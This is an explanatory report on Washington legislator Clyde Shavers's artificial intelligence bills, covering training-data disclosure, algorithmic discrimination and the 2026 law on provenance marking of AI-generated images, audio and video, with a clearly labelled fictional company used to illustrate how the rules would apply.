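# Washington State Representative Clyde Shavers's bills on artificial intelligence

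## Clyde Shavers and his route to AI legislation

Clyde Shavers, a Democrat, has represented the 10th district in the Washington State House of Representatives since January 2023. Since 2024 he has introduced a series of bills on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them would require companies to disclose information such as what material they trained a system on or whether AI generated an image. One of these bills, House Bill 1170 (HB 1170), became law in 2026 and deals with the marking of AI-made images, audio and video. Shavers also co-sponsored HB 2225, a law on companion chatbots that passed the same year. Representative Lisa Callan was its lead sponsor, at the governor's request.

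Shavers graduated from the US Naval Academy, served as a Navy officer and then studied law at Yale. He sits on the House technology committee, which held the first hearing on his 2025 bill on training data, and on the state's AI Task Force, which recommends AI legislation.

Shavers first won his seat in 2022 by 211 votes, with 37,375 to 37,164 for the Republican incumbent, Greg Gilday, according to Ballotpedia's *Clyde Shavers*. He won by a wider margin in 2024, with 53.21% of the vote to 46.6% for the Republican Carrie Kennedy, according to the Washington Secretary of State's *November 5, 2024 General Election Results* (2024). All 98 House seats were on the ballot again on November 3, 2026, and Ballotpedia lists Robert Hicks as Shavers's challenger in that August's primary. *2026 Washington General Election Results*, an election-night tally by Hense (2026), showed winners in only 12 House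 races, and Shavers's race was still undecided. His current term runs to January 11, 2027.

### How a bill becomes law in Washington

Washington's legislature has a House of 98 members and a Senate of 49. Its session starts each January and lasts up to 105 days in odd-numbered years and 60 in even-numbered years. The two years make up a biennium, and the shorter second session leaves little time to redraft a complicated bill.

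A bill's prime sponsor is the legislator who introduces it and leads on it. Other legislators can co-sponsor the bill to show support, but they aren't in charge of the text. Sometimes a senator introduces a matching bill, called a companion, so that both chambers can start work at the same time. The governor or the attorney general can also ask a legislator to introduce a bill that began in their office, and that legislator is then its prime sponsor.

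A House bill goes first to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether it gets a hearing. Companies, advocacy groups and members of the public testify, and the committee then votes. It can approve the bill unchanged or replace it with a rewritten version, called a substitute. A bill that costs the state money usually then goes to a budget committee, which can replace the first substitute with a second. Because of these substitutes, the same bill appears in the records under several labels. SHB 1170, for instance, is the substitute version of HB 1170. Committee votes depend a good deal on party numbers, and Democrats held the House 59 to 39 in the 2025–26 biennium.

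After a bill passes committee, the Rules Committee must send it to the floor, where members can amend it again before the final vote. Passage requires a majority of all members, which is 50 votes in the House and 25 in the Senate. The Senate then repeats the process. If senators change the text, the House must agree to their amendments or the two chambers must negotiate a common version. The governor can sign the bill, veto all or part of it, or let it become law without a signature.

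Each session also has cutoff dates, and a bill that misses one usually goes no further that year. If this happens in the first year of a biennium, the bill carries over to the second year under the same number, and its sponsor can try again. If it hasn't passed by the end of the second year, it expires, and anyone who still wants it has to introduce a new bill in the next legislature.

In March 2025 Shavers told his local paper, the Whidbey News-Times, that neither of his AI bills that year, HB 1168 and HB 1170, would pass that session (*Future of AI bills uncertain*, 2025). Both carried over to 2026, when only HB 1170 passed.

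### The bills and his part in them

| Bill | Session | Subject | Shavers's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1951 | 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | Sponsor | Did not pass |
| HB 1168 | 2025, carried over to 2026 | Training data | Prime sponsor | Did not pass |
| HB 1170 | 2025, carried over to 2026 | Marking AI-made images, audio and video | Prime sponsor | Became law in 2026 |
| HB 2503 and HB 2667 | 2026 | Transparency about training data and automated decisions | Prime sponsor | Did not pass |
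| HB 2225 | 2026 | Companion chatbots | Co-sponsor | Became law in 2026 |
| HB 2157 | 2026 | High-risk AI systems | Co-sponsor | Did not pass |

"Training data" in the table means the material an AI model learns from, and "algorithmic discrimination" means unlawful unequal treatment of people that results from an automated system's output. The Whidbey News-Times calls Shavers the sponsor of HB 1951 but doesn't specify whether he was the prime sponsor or a co-sponsor. Newspapers normally use "sponsor" for the member who introduced the bill.

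Shavers led one of the two AI laws in the table, HB 1170. In a survey of the session's AI bills, *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*, public radio reporter Sanford (2026) writes that Governor Bob Ferguson requested the other, the chatbot bill, and listed it among his top priorities. Lisa Wellman, a Democrat who had spent decades in the technology industry, including at Apple, sponsored its Senate companion. Sanford describes no comparable push from the governor for HB 1170. Shavers also co-sponsored HB 2157, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems and protected people from algorithmic discrimination.

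Shavers's first AI bill, HB 1951, failed. It was about how companies use AI and how that affects people, for example when software screens out job applicants from certain demographic groups. His two bills of 2025 were narrower. Both were about disclosure, and neither required anyone to show that an AI system had treated people fairly. A disclosure duty is easier to write and check, since a regulator can see whether a company has posted a document or attached a label. But it does less for rejected job applicants, who may learn something about the system and still not get the job.

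### The AI Task Force and the Transparency Coalition

The legislature created the AI Task Force in 2024 through Senate Bill 5838 and put the attorney general's office in charge of running it. Ferguson was attorney general at the time and had asked for the bill, which is probably why some news reports credit the task force to him. Its members include legislators, academics and representatives of technology companies, labor and civil-liberties groups. The law required the task force to send the governor and the legislature a preliminary report by the end of 2024, an interim report by December 1, 2025 and a final report by July 1, 2026.

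That timetable became an argument against Shavers's bills. Richmond's *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property* covered the committee hearing on HB 1168 during the 2025 session, when the final report was more than a year off. Many of the people who testified, and several legislators, wanted the task force's suggestions before the legislature acted on any bill. Representative Stephanie Barnard, a Republican, also wanted to wait because HB 1168 closely followed a California law from the year before, and Washington could first see how that law worked. She also objected that Washington companies would get less time to comply than California companies.

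Cindy Ryu, the Democrat who chaired the committee, refused to wait for Congress or the task force, calling these "not viable options for me". The committee soon voted the bill through. Shavers was more accommodating, telling Richmond that the bill would keep changing and that he looked forward to working with the task force, of which he was a member.

Waiting for the task force's final report would have meant passing nothing before 2027, because the report was due months after the 2026 session ended. By 2027, every bill of the 2025–26 biennium would have expired. Waiting did have advantages. A task force can find problems in a draft that a short committee hearing will miss, and California's experience would have provided evidence about costs. The House did not pass HB 1168 in 2025 anyway, so the committee's hurry gained the bill little.

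Shavers also worked on the bills with the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that campaigns for state laws on AI and has training data as one of its main concerns. Two technology entrepreneurs, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founded it. Jaisimha, identified in Richmond's report as an affiliate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Washington, argues there that companies that scrape data (collect it automatically, often from websites) already keep track of what they took, so they have the records that HB 1168 would have made them publish. He is well placed to know, but his group wanted the bill to pass, and preparing a document for the public is a somewhat different task from keeping an internal log.

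### His case for state regulation

Shavers has made his case mostly in short remarks to reporters. In 2025 he told Richmond, "We need to place those safeguards to ensure that there is accountability." For training data, this accountability is indirect. A developer publishes where its data came from and whether any of it is under copyright, and a writer or photographer who finds their own work listed can then contest its use. The disclosure duty doesn't settle whether the developer was entitled to use the work, so it only helps if outsiders read the disclosure and have a legal claim to bring.

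His argument for labeling AI-made media is closer to a right to know. He told Sanford in March 2026 that "the public deserves clear notice" when an AI system has generated or altered something. A year earlier, he had explained to the Whidbey News-Times that people find it harder and harder to tell what is real. A label helps viewers as soon as they notice it, whether or not anyone goes to court.

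He described 2026 to Sanford as "kind of the beginning" of the state's attempt to deal with AI. He was by then in his third session of AI bills, but Washington still had no major AI regulation. In 2025 Shavers had told the Whidbey News-Times that the start was slow because the technology is new, it develops quickly, and many people don't know how it can do harm.

In both 2025 and 2026, Shavers said he wanted to protect the public without holding AI back. He told Richmond that AI was at "a critical point" and that the aim was to let it keep growing while making sure it helps people. Wellman was more critical, telling Sanford that she had not seen responsible oversight of the products companies were releasing. Shavers's remarks contain no comparable criticism of the industry.

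Aodhan Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told Sanford that overregulation could leave people without access to some AI tools or their full capability. He also worried that companies would have to follow many similar but slightly different state laws, where complying with one might mean breaking another. Shavers's bills partly address this second concern, whether or not he intended them to, because HB 1168 and HB 1170 both started from Californian models. A company that already complies in California has less to do in Washington if the texts match, but each amendment made to satisfy someone in Olympia, the state capital, can move the text away from California's. Barnard, by contrast, thought HB 1168 was so close to the Californian law that Washington could wait. Shavers has said little about how much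 cost or inconsistency he would accept.

He has also said little about the federal government. In 2025 he told the Whidbey News-Times that safeguards need a joint effort by the states and the federal government, but did not say what each should do. That same year President Donald Trump pushed for a ten-year ban on states adopting their own AI regulations. The proposal stalled, and Washington state legislators told Sanford that the lack of federal action made their own work more urgent. Shavers's remarks in that report were published on March 2, 2026, ten days before the session ended. By then the year's training-data proposals had failed, but HB 1170 was still moving through the legislature.

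## Documenting training data and automated decisions: the bills that did not pass

Shavers tried twice to make AI developers publish a description of their training data, with HB 1168 in 2025 and HB 2503 in 2026. Two other bills, HB 1951 in 2024 and HB 2667 in 2026, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, and none of the four passed.

### What HB 1168 would have required

HB 1168 covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. As Shavers filed it, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1168* (2025) defined a developer as anyone who designed, coded, produced or substantially modified an AI system for the public to use. This included companies, state and local agencies, and businesses that retrained someone else's model in a way that materially changed how it worked. The bill excluded tools used only by a company's affiliates or a hospital's medical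 staff.

Developers would have had to post the documentation on their websites by January 1, 2026, and again before each later release or substantial modification. The requirement would have covered systems released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid.

The main part of the documentation was a twelve-item "high-level summary" of the datasets. Developers would have had to name the sources or owners of the data and state whether they had bought or licensed it, whether it included personal information, and whether any of it was under copyright, trademark or patent. They would also have had to give the number of data points, at least as a rough range, and describe their types. The remaining items covered the purpose of the data, any cleaning or other changes, aggregate information about consumers, the dates of collection and first use, and any use of synthetic data (artificial data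 generated from real examples).

The bill exempted systems whose only purpose was security or flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal body.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for $5,000 per violation, with each day out of compliance counted as a separate violation. A developer that posted nothing would have owed $150,000 after 30 days and about $1.8 million after a year. Those penalties would have been significant for a startup, but a large AI company could have paid them to keep its data private.

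The House technology committee replaced this text on January 28, 2025, by 8 votes to 5, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025). The retailers' association described the vote as along party lines in Washington Retail's *AI Transparency and Disclosure bills advance* (2025). The new version, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1168* (2025), covered only those "primarily engaged" in making AI systems for sale or public use. It excluded businesses that build AI purely for internal use or research, and those that connect to another company's model through an application programming interface (API) without substantially changing it. A shop that adds a purchased chatbot to its website, for example, would have had nothing to publish. The fine stayed at $5,000 a day, but the attorney general first had to give the developer 45 days to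 fix any violation that could be fixed.

The committee also deleted the item on copyright, trademark and patents. Developers would still have had to state whether data was bought, licensed or publicly available, but that would not have shown whether it was under copyright, as a photograph on a public website usually is. This was a serious loss for artists and writers, since copyright was one of the main reasons supporters gave for the bill.

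### The 2026 version, HB 2503

Shavers introduced a new bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2503* (2026), on January 15, 2026. It kept the "primarily engaged" test but excluded public agencies and tribal nations from the definition of a developer. It also moved the first deadline to January 1, 2027, and added an exemption for systems already subject to federal food, drug and medical device law.

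The summary now had eleven items. It covered copyright again, but developers had to name only the sources of their data and no longer the owners. Like HB 1168, the bill required a "high-level" summary without defining the term. The definition of a substantial modification no longer mentioned retraining, and a change counted only if it affected the system in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. On one reading, developers could have skipped the documentation for updates they had planned.

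A new clause in HB 2503 would have required developers to follow the generally acknowledged state of the art "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets." A year earlier, during the committee's work on HB 1168, Republican Representative Joshua Penner proposed a version with trade-secret protections, Richmond reported, and the committee voted it down. Shelley Kloba, the committee's Democratic vice chair, called it a "loophole" that would let companies hide whatever data they chose to label a trade secret. In 2026 Kloba co-sponsored HB 2503, which included the trade-secret clause.

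HB 2503 made enforcement tougher in one respect. It dropped the daily fine and the 45-day grace period and made a violation an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. HB 1168 had left enforcement to the attorney general, while the Consumer Protection Act also lets injured people sue. Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, welcomed the change in *HB 2503 (AI Training data)*, testimony to the committee, because the attorney general's office was short of money. At the 2025 hearing, business groups had objected to private lawsuits, which HB 1168 did not provide for but HB 2503 would have allowed.

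### What a developer would have published

Suppose a fictional company, Alder Pictures, releases an image generator trained on two billion captioned pictures. Its entry under HB 2503 as introduced might read as follows.

| Item | Alder's invented answer |
|---|---|
| Sources | Public web pages; one stock-photo library |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Captions teach the model which words go with which images |
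| Number of data points | About 2 billion image-caption pairs |
| Types of data points | Photographs, drawings and diagrams with English captions |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Yes, includes copyrighted images |
| Bought or licensed | Stock photos licensed; web images neither bought nor licensed |
| Personal information | Yes, includes pictures of identifiable people |
| Aggregate consumer information | No |
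| Cleaning or processing | Removed duplicates and very small images |
| Dates | First training March 2026; last major update September 2026 |
| Synthetic data | Yes, software rewrote some captions |

A photographer would learn from this entry that Alder used copyrighted web images without a license, but not whether their own pictures were among the two billion, because the bill did not require a list of files or a search tool. The entry also would not establish whether Alder's use was lawful. Someone worried about family photos would likewise learn that the data includes identifiable people, but not which ones.

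If Alder named a published dataset in the first row, outsiders could download and inspect it, but if it wrote only "public web pages," they wouldn't know which pages to inspect. The bill did not set a required level of detail, and the trade-secret clause would have given Alder an argument for the vaguer answer.

### How California's law has worked

AB 2013, the California law on which Shavers modeled HB 1168, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers more businesses than HB 2503 would have. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, advises companies that build generative AI for their own systems, or materially modify another firm's model, to check whether the law covers them. HB 2503's "primarily engaged" test would have exempted many of these companies in Washington.

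California's text is also looser in some ways. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law leaves "high-level" undefined and has no provision on trade secrets. It also sets no penalty of its own, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published some documentation by the deadline, though the level of detail varied.

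Those first disclosures are fairly general. OpenAI and Anthropic both stated that their training data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anthropic added that personal information enters the data as a byproduct of collecting public web pages. Anyone who knows how developers build these models could have guessed both points. Several other large developers had published nothing by early 2026. Goodwin expects many companies to base their disclosures on the first ones, which may make short, general summaries the norm.

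Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels speech, in violation of the First. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, calls the law modest on its face but thinks the case matters because companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. A Washington law on the same model would be an obvious target for those arguments.

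On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues, Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The judge accepted that a training dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had made general arguments about the industry and had not shown what made its own datasets distinctive, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The company can still try to prove that its datasets are distinctive, and it has appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling on the appeal later in 2026.

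### The arguments for and against disclosure

At the January 2025 hearing on HB 1168, supporters argued that the public knows very little about the data used to train generative AI, including whether it contains personal information. They also cited racial stereotyping by image generators and copyright problems when a tool reproduces its training material word for word.

Pincus gave the committee a more specific case in 2026. Stanford researchers discovered in 2023 that an image database contained child abuse material. Developers had already used it to train many image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The database's owners later took it offline, but that did not change the models already trained on it. Those models are more likely to generate such images, and nobody has a complete list of them. This is a good argument for naming datasets but a weaker one for a general summary, since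 an entry like Alder's would not have revealed that the company had used that database.

The Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, the Washington Retail Association and TechNet, a network of technology executives, testified against HB 1168. Rose Feliciano of TechNet warned that developers might have to reveal trade secrets, Richmond reported. Supporters replied that many models are trained on the same datasets and differ because of the skill used to build them. Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, testified neither for nor against the bill. The Washington State Legislature's summary of that testimony compares a training-data disclosure to a nutrition label, which informs shoppers without revealing the recipe.

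The comparison holds for a short list of sources but less well for a detailed one, which could show competitors where a developer found unusually good data. California's experience so far favors the supporters, since several leading companies have published summaries and xAI could not convince the judge with a general claim. But those summaries are so vague that they hardly test the objection.

Retailers also worried about the burden of complying. The substitute bill's exclusions addressed much of this concern, at least for shops that only use another company's model. Among developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met California's deadline, but that doesn't show what compliance would cost a firm with ten employees.

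Business groups wanted the legislature to wait for the AI Task Force. On September 25, 2025, the task force voted 14 to 1, with two abstentions, for a recommendation on training data. The Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) recommends that the legislature require developers to publish where their training data came from, how they acquired it, how much they have and how they prepared it. Under the recommendation, developers should also assess how well the data represents different demographic groups, languages and types of content, and explain how they check it for bias. Trade secrets would stay protected.

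HB 2503, which Shavers introduced about six weeks after the report came out, matched only part of the recommendation. It covered sources, quantities and trade-secret protection, but not representation or bias. It also required a statement on copyright, which the recommendation did not list.

### How HB 1168 and HB 2503 ended

HB 1168 needed the House Appropriations Committee's approval because enforcing it would cost the attorney general's office money. The office estimated the cost at $1.6 million for 2025–27, $1 million for 2027–29 and $0.5 million for 2029–31. The committee heard the bill on February 25, 2025, but did not vote on it by the deadline three days later.

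The Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State* (2025) blames the bill's failure on lobbying by Microsoft, Amazon and national technology groups, and on a state budget shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion. The missed deadline and the cost estimate are on record, but the account of the lobbying comes from a group that had helped Shavers with the bill. The article also says that "a few key Democrats" on the committee backed away, but does not name them. The estimated cost of $1.6 million was tiny next to a two-year budget of about $70 billion, though in a year of cuts any new expense gave doubtful members a respectable reason to say no.

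LegiList's *HB 1168* shows that the bill carried over and went back to the technology committee on January 12, 2026, and lists no later action. On January 15, Shavers introduced HB 2503 in its place.

The technology committee heard the new bill on January 21 and approved a substitute on January 28, and the bill went to Appropriations on January 30, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026). A machine-written summary on the tracking site BillTrack50 (2026) includes a duty to describe steps taken to remove child sexual abuse material from the data. The introduced text has no such duty, so the committee probably added it after the hearing.

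HB 2503 never left Appropriations, and there is no recorded reason. Cost is a fair guess, given the committee and what had happened the year before, and the short session may also have contributed. Both bills expired when the session ended on March 12, 2026.

### Automated decisions: HB 1951 and HB 2667

HB 1951, the 2024 bill on algorithmic discrimination, did not pass before the 2023–24 biennium ended. Shavers returned to the subject with HB 2667 on January 26, 2026. Stephanie Barnard, the senior Republican on the technology committee, co-sponsored HB 2667 a year after voting against HB 1168.

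*House Bill 2667* (2026) covered "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and parole. It placed nearly all its duties on the deployer, the business that uses a high-risk AI system. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination relied on existing state and federal law, so it created no new protected groups.

From July 1, 2027, deployers would have had to:

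- use industry-standard means to protect people from foreseeable discrimination;
- run a risk management program based on a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- complete an impact assessment for each system, covering its purpose, data, outputs and risks, and keep it for at least three years;
- review each system every year, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

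The bill would have let firms with fewer than 50 employees skip the assessment and the annual review under certain conditions, including that they give consumers a similar assessment from the system's developer. The bill defined developers but gave them no duties, so a small firm's exemption could depend on an assessment that the developer did not have to write.

Before making a decision, an employer would have had to tell a job applicant that it was using such a system, describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and provide contact details. This duty would have begun earlier, on July 1, 2026. Applicants would not have gained a right to an explanation, an appeal or human review.

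The definition of a high-risk system was narrow as well. The system had to make the decision itself or be a "substantial factor" in it, meaning one that weighed more than any other. If an employer gave a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the bill would not have applied, however biased the score. The bill also excluded technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if its usage policy banned unlawful content. An employer who asked a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés could probably have relied on that exclusion.

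Under the bill, only the attorney general could enforce these duties, after 45 days' written notice, and a first-time violator would have 60 days to fix the problem. Courts would presume that deployers who complied with the bill had used reasonable care. Government agencies would have one separate duty, to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

These provisions were milder than what the Washington State AI Task Force had advised. Its members had voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to recommend governance duties for developers as well as deployers, and public disclosure of how both manage risk. The milder text may help explain Barnard's support, though that is an inference.

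HB 2667 never got a hearing. BillTrack50's *HB2667* (2026) shows no action after the bill was referred to the technology committee on the day Shavers introduced it. The committee already had another bill on the subject, HB 2157, which Shavers had co-sponsored. Its lead sponsor was Cindy Ryu, the committee's chair. According to Brewer's *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026), HB 2157 would have required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Washington State Legislature's *Committee Documents* (2026) lists it for a committee vote on January 27, one day after HB 2667 arrived. A second bill on the same subject as the chair's own had poor prospects, though no public statement from Ryu confirms that this was the reason HB 2667 got no hearing.

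The Senate counterpart, SB 6284, got further. Marko Liias, a Democrat who also sat on the AI Task Force, introduced it on January 22, and six Democrats and three Republicans sponsored it. A Senate committee approved a substitute on February 3, and the budget committee, Ways & Means, held a hearing on February 6, according to LegiScan's *WA SB6284* (2026). Ways & Means did not vote on it. Cost may have stopped this bill too, but the only evidence is that it died in the budget committee.

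## Marking AI-made images, audio and video: House Bill 1170

Governor Ferguson signed HB 1170 on March 24, 2026, the same day as HB 2225, the law on companion chatbots. HB 1170 takes effect on February 1, 2027, and requires large providers of image, audio and video generators to put hidden data in what their systems produce, so that people can check whether it came from AI. They don't have to add a visible label. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them offer one, along with a free tool for checking files.

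### Who the law covers and what they must do

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), enacted as chapter 167 of that year's laws, applies to a "covered provider", meaning a person or company that makes a generative AI system that has over 1,000,000 monthly users and that consumers in Washington can use for personal purposes. The threshold applies to each system, so a company with two systems of 600,000 monthly users each would apparently not be covered. State, local and tribal governments are exempt.

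The act doesn't specify whether the million users must be in Washington. A note attached to a Senate amendment with the same wording, the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* (2026), limits the count to users "within Washington". But the act mentions the state only when describing where the system is available, so a worldwide count is the more natural reading. A Washington-only count would cover few AI systems, because the state has only about eight million people.

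A covered provider must include provenance data in any image, audio or video that its system creates or "materially alters". The requirement doesn't cover text. Provenance data shows where content came from and how it has changed, and it can be in the content itself or in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file). Minor modifications don't count as material alterations, and the act lists cropping, resizing, sharpening, noise removal, format conversion and changes to brightness, contrast or color. A provider would have to mark a holiday photo if someone used its AI to add a person, but not if they only brightened it. The act also lists "applying filters", although some AI filters change a face a great deal. To rely on this for such a filter, a provider would have to argue that the new face didn't significantly change what viewers perceive.

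The data must let a user assess whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content, but it need not identify any individual. The whole duty applies only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", a phrase the act does not define.

Providers must also use reasonable methods to make the data difficult to remove or tamper with. They meet this requirement if they use a commonly supported technical standard. The act's one example is the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a voluntary standard that large technology companies are developing. Under it, a file carries a digitally signed record of its origin and edits, and software can check the signature to detect tampering with the record.

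The law does not apply to systems that only enlarge images, reduce noise or compress files, and it does not require companies to reveal trade secrets. It also exempts services that provide only video games or "interactive experiences", including online shops. The law does not define an interactive experience, and a company might claim that its image generator is one because it responds to users' prompts. In a letter to the House technology committee about an earlier draft, Consumer Reports (2026) called a similar exemption too broad.

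The law also exempts business-to-business sales and licensing. If a popular photo app uses an image model licensed from another company, the license is exempt, and the app's maker could argue that it did not "produce" the system. To address this, earlier drafts would have required model companies to include the marking requirement in their licenses and to revoke the license of anyone they knew had disabled the marks.

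Only the attorney general can enforce the provider's duties, under the Consumer Protection Act. Companies get no grace period to fix a violation, and they can't use their terms of service to make customers waive the law's protections.

### A picture that someone crops and screenshots

Suppose Alder Pictures, the fictional company from the previous section, has three million monthly users, some of them in Washington. One user asks for a photograph of a flooded street in Everett and downloads the result. Alder's system created the picture, so the file must contain provenance data. Alder attaches a C2PA record that identifies its generator as the source.

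The user then crops out a garbled street sign. Cropping is a minor modification, but the list of minor modifications only determines when an AI edit of existing material needs a mark, so Alder must still mark a picture that its own system created. If the user crops the picture in Alder's editor, the new file still needs the data. If they use another company's ordinary photo software, the data remains only if that software preserves it, which HB 1170 doesn't require.

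Finally, a friend takes a screenshot and posts it online. The screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the C2PA record. A watermark hidden in the pixels might survive, but metadata alone satisfies the law. Alder has probably complied and the friend has broken no rule, but people who see the post have no provenance data to check.

Republican Representative Couture (2026) proposed an amendment to *2SHB 1170* stating explicitly that marks need not survive substantial changes by a human user. The House rejected it. Senators later added the provision on commonly supported standards, which gives providers much of the same protection.

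### How the text changed

The drafts called a visible or audible label a "manifest disclosure" and a hidden, machine-readable mark a "latent disclosure". The law uses neither term.

| | Original, January 2025 | Second substitute, January 2026 | Passed by the House, February 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Companies with annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as second substitute | Makers of systems with over 1,000,000 monthly users, open to consumers for personal use |
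| Free detection tool | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Visible label | Provider must offer users the option | Provider must offer users the option | Provider must offer users the option | Not required |
| Hidden data | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | Same, plus personal data if the user opts in | Same as second substitute | Enough to assess whether the provider's AI made or materially altered the content |
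| Resistance to removal | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, if feasible | Difficult to remove, if feasible | Same as second substitute | Difficult to remove, by reasonable methods |
| Licensed systems | License must preserve the hidden mark | License must preserve the hidden mark | Same, except for internal business use | Exempt |
| Government agencies | No disclosure duty | No disclosure duty | No disclosure duty | Must disclose AI systems that deal with consumers |
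| Who can sue | Attorney general and injured people | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | None stated | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2028 | February 1, 2027 |

The first version, *House Bill 1170* (2025), closely followed a California law, SB 942. The committee's first rewrite, *Substitute House Bill 1170* (2025), made few changes, mainly exempting government agencies and tribal nations and giving companies 45 days to fix violations. The House did not pass it that year.

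The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) removed the 45 days but ended private lawsuits. It also replaced the user count with thresholds for revenue and computing power, and a company had to exceed both. Only the largest AI models require enough training to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Image generators usually need far less, so the bill would probably not have covered companies that make only image generators, however popular their product.

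Republicans amended the bill on the House floor on February 13. Barnard's amendment to *2SHB 1170* (2026) made the bill stricter by ending the exemption for television, streaming and movies. Couture added the exemption for enlarging images, reducing noise and compressing files. The House rejected an amendment by Penner to restore the 45 days and one by Keaton that would have required the attorney general to prove that a feasible marking method existed before suing.

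The Senate then reduced the duties but applied them to more companies. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), senators removed the requirements for a detection tool and both kinds of disclosure, and moved the start date forward by 11 months. They also brought back the million-user test, so the bill again covered smaller companies with popular image generators.

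*E2SHB 1170* (Liias, 2026) added a sentence requiring provenance data to let a user assess where the content came from. This prevents a provider from satisfying the law with a code that only its own staff can read. But a user still needs software to read the data, and the law no longer requires anyone to supply that software.

Some published accounts describe provisions that are not in the law. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, published after the signing, lists the detection tool as a requirement. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) mentions a maximum fine of $100,000 per provider. That figure comes from an earlier Senate committee amendment, where it applied only to companies that violated a court injunction. The enacted text sets no cap or penalty of its own, so the general penalties of the Consumer Protection Act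 apply.

### Shavers's promise of a clear notice

When the House first passed the bill, Shavers said that if AI made or changed something, "people deserve a clear notice. Every time." He also called the bill "a simple label of transparency". Both statements appear in the Washington House Democrats' *House Passes Shavers’ bill on AI content notification*.

Even the version the House had just passed did not guarantee this. It required providers to offer a visible label, but the person making the image could decline it, as someone who wanted to deceive others would. The final law doesn't require providers to offer a visible label. It gives viewers a way to check some files, which is useful to journalists and fact-checkers but doesn't alert people who don't check.

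In a letter, Consumer Reports described one person who reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a fake video of Elon Musk endorsing an investment. A hidden mark would have helped only if the victim had suspected the video and known how to check it. Consumer Reports also identified sexual images made without consent as by far the most common use of deepfakes. Provenance data does little for the people depicted, because the images can humiliate them even when viewers know the images are fake.

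### The duty on government agencies

The Senate also added a requirement that, from February 1, 2027, government agencies offering an AI system for dealing with consumers tell each consumer, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system. Shavers's HB 2667 contained a similar duty. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it can't use a "dark pattern", meaning a design that misleads people into doing something they didn't intend. Agencies must give the notice even when the use of AI is obvious, but can do so through a link to another page.

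The agency duty depends on the term "artificial intelligence system", which the act doesn't define. The act gives the term the same meaning as in its first section, but that section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "generative artificial intelligence". The 2025 substitute defined the term, and the January 2026 rewrite removed the definition, but senators still referred to it when they wrote the agency duty a month later. A city could reasonably use the broad definition of "artificial intelligence" instead. It would then have to disclose a chatbot on its website, and perhaps a phone line that uses speech recognition. The legislature meets again in January 2027 and could fix the mistake before the duty begins.

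The act also gives the attorney general no specific power to enforce this duty, because its enforcement section covers only the chapter on private providers and the agency duty is in a separate chapter of state law.

The Association of Washington Cities' *Action needed* (2026) called the duty an unfunded mandate and asked members to urge their representatives to reject the Senate's version. The association had ignored HB 1170 until the amendment because nothing in the bill had affected local governments. The association did not estimate the cost. A notice on a chatbot page should be cheap, but a city would first have to find out which of its services use AI, and the missing definition makes that harder.

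WaTech, the state's technology agency, told the Senate budget committee that it couldn't afford to meet the technical requirements for providers and asked to be exempted from them. The committee exempted state and local governments from the marking duty but not from the disclosure duty.

### Removable marks and compelled speech

The main technical objection was that people can remove any watermark. At the first hearing, opponents argued that the bill therefore required technology that did not exist, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2025). A year later they added that unreliable marks would give people a false sense of security. Supporters replied that the large developers already had the necessary tools and had begun to implement California's law.

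Companies can mark their files, as the supporters said, but the opponents were right that the marks don't always last. This was a problem for the original bill's standard, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the enacted standard is much easier to meet. A mark can help to show that a file came from AI. The false sense of security remains a problem, because a file without provenance data could be a real photograph, an AI image that has lost its mark or the output of a generator too small for the law to cover.

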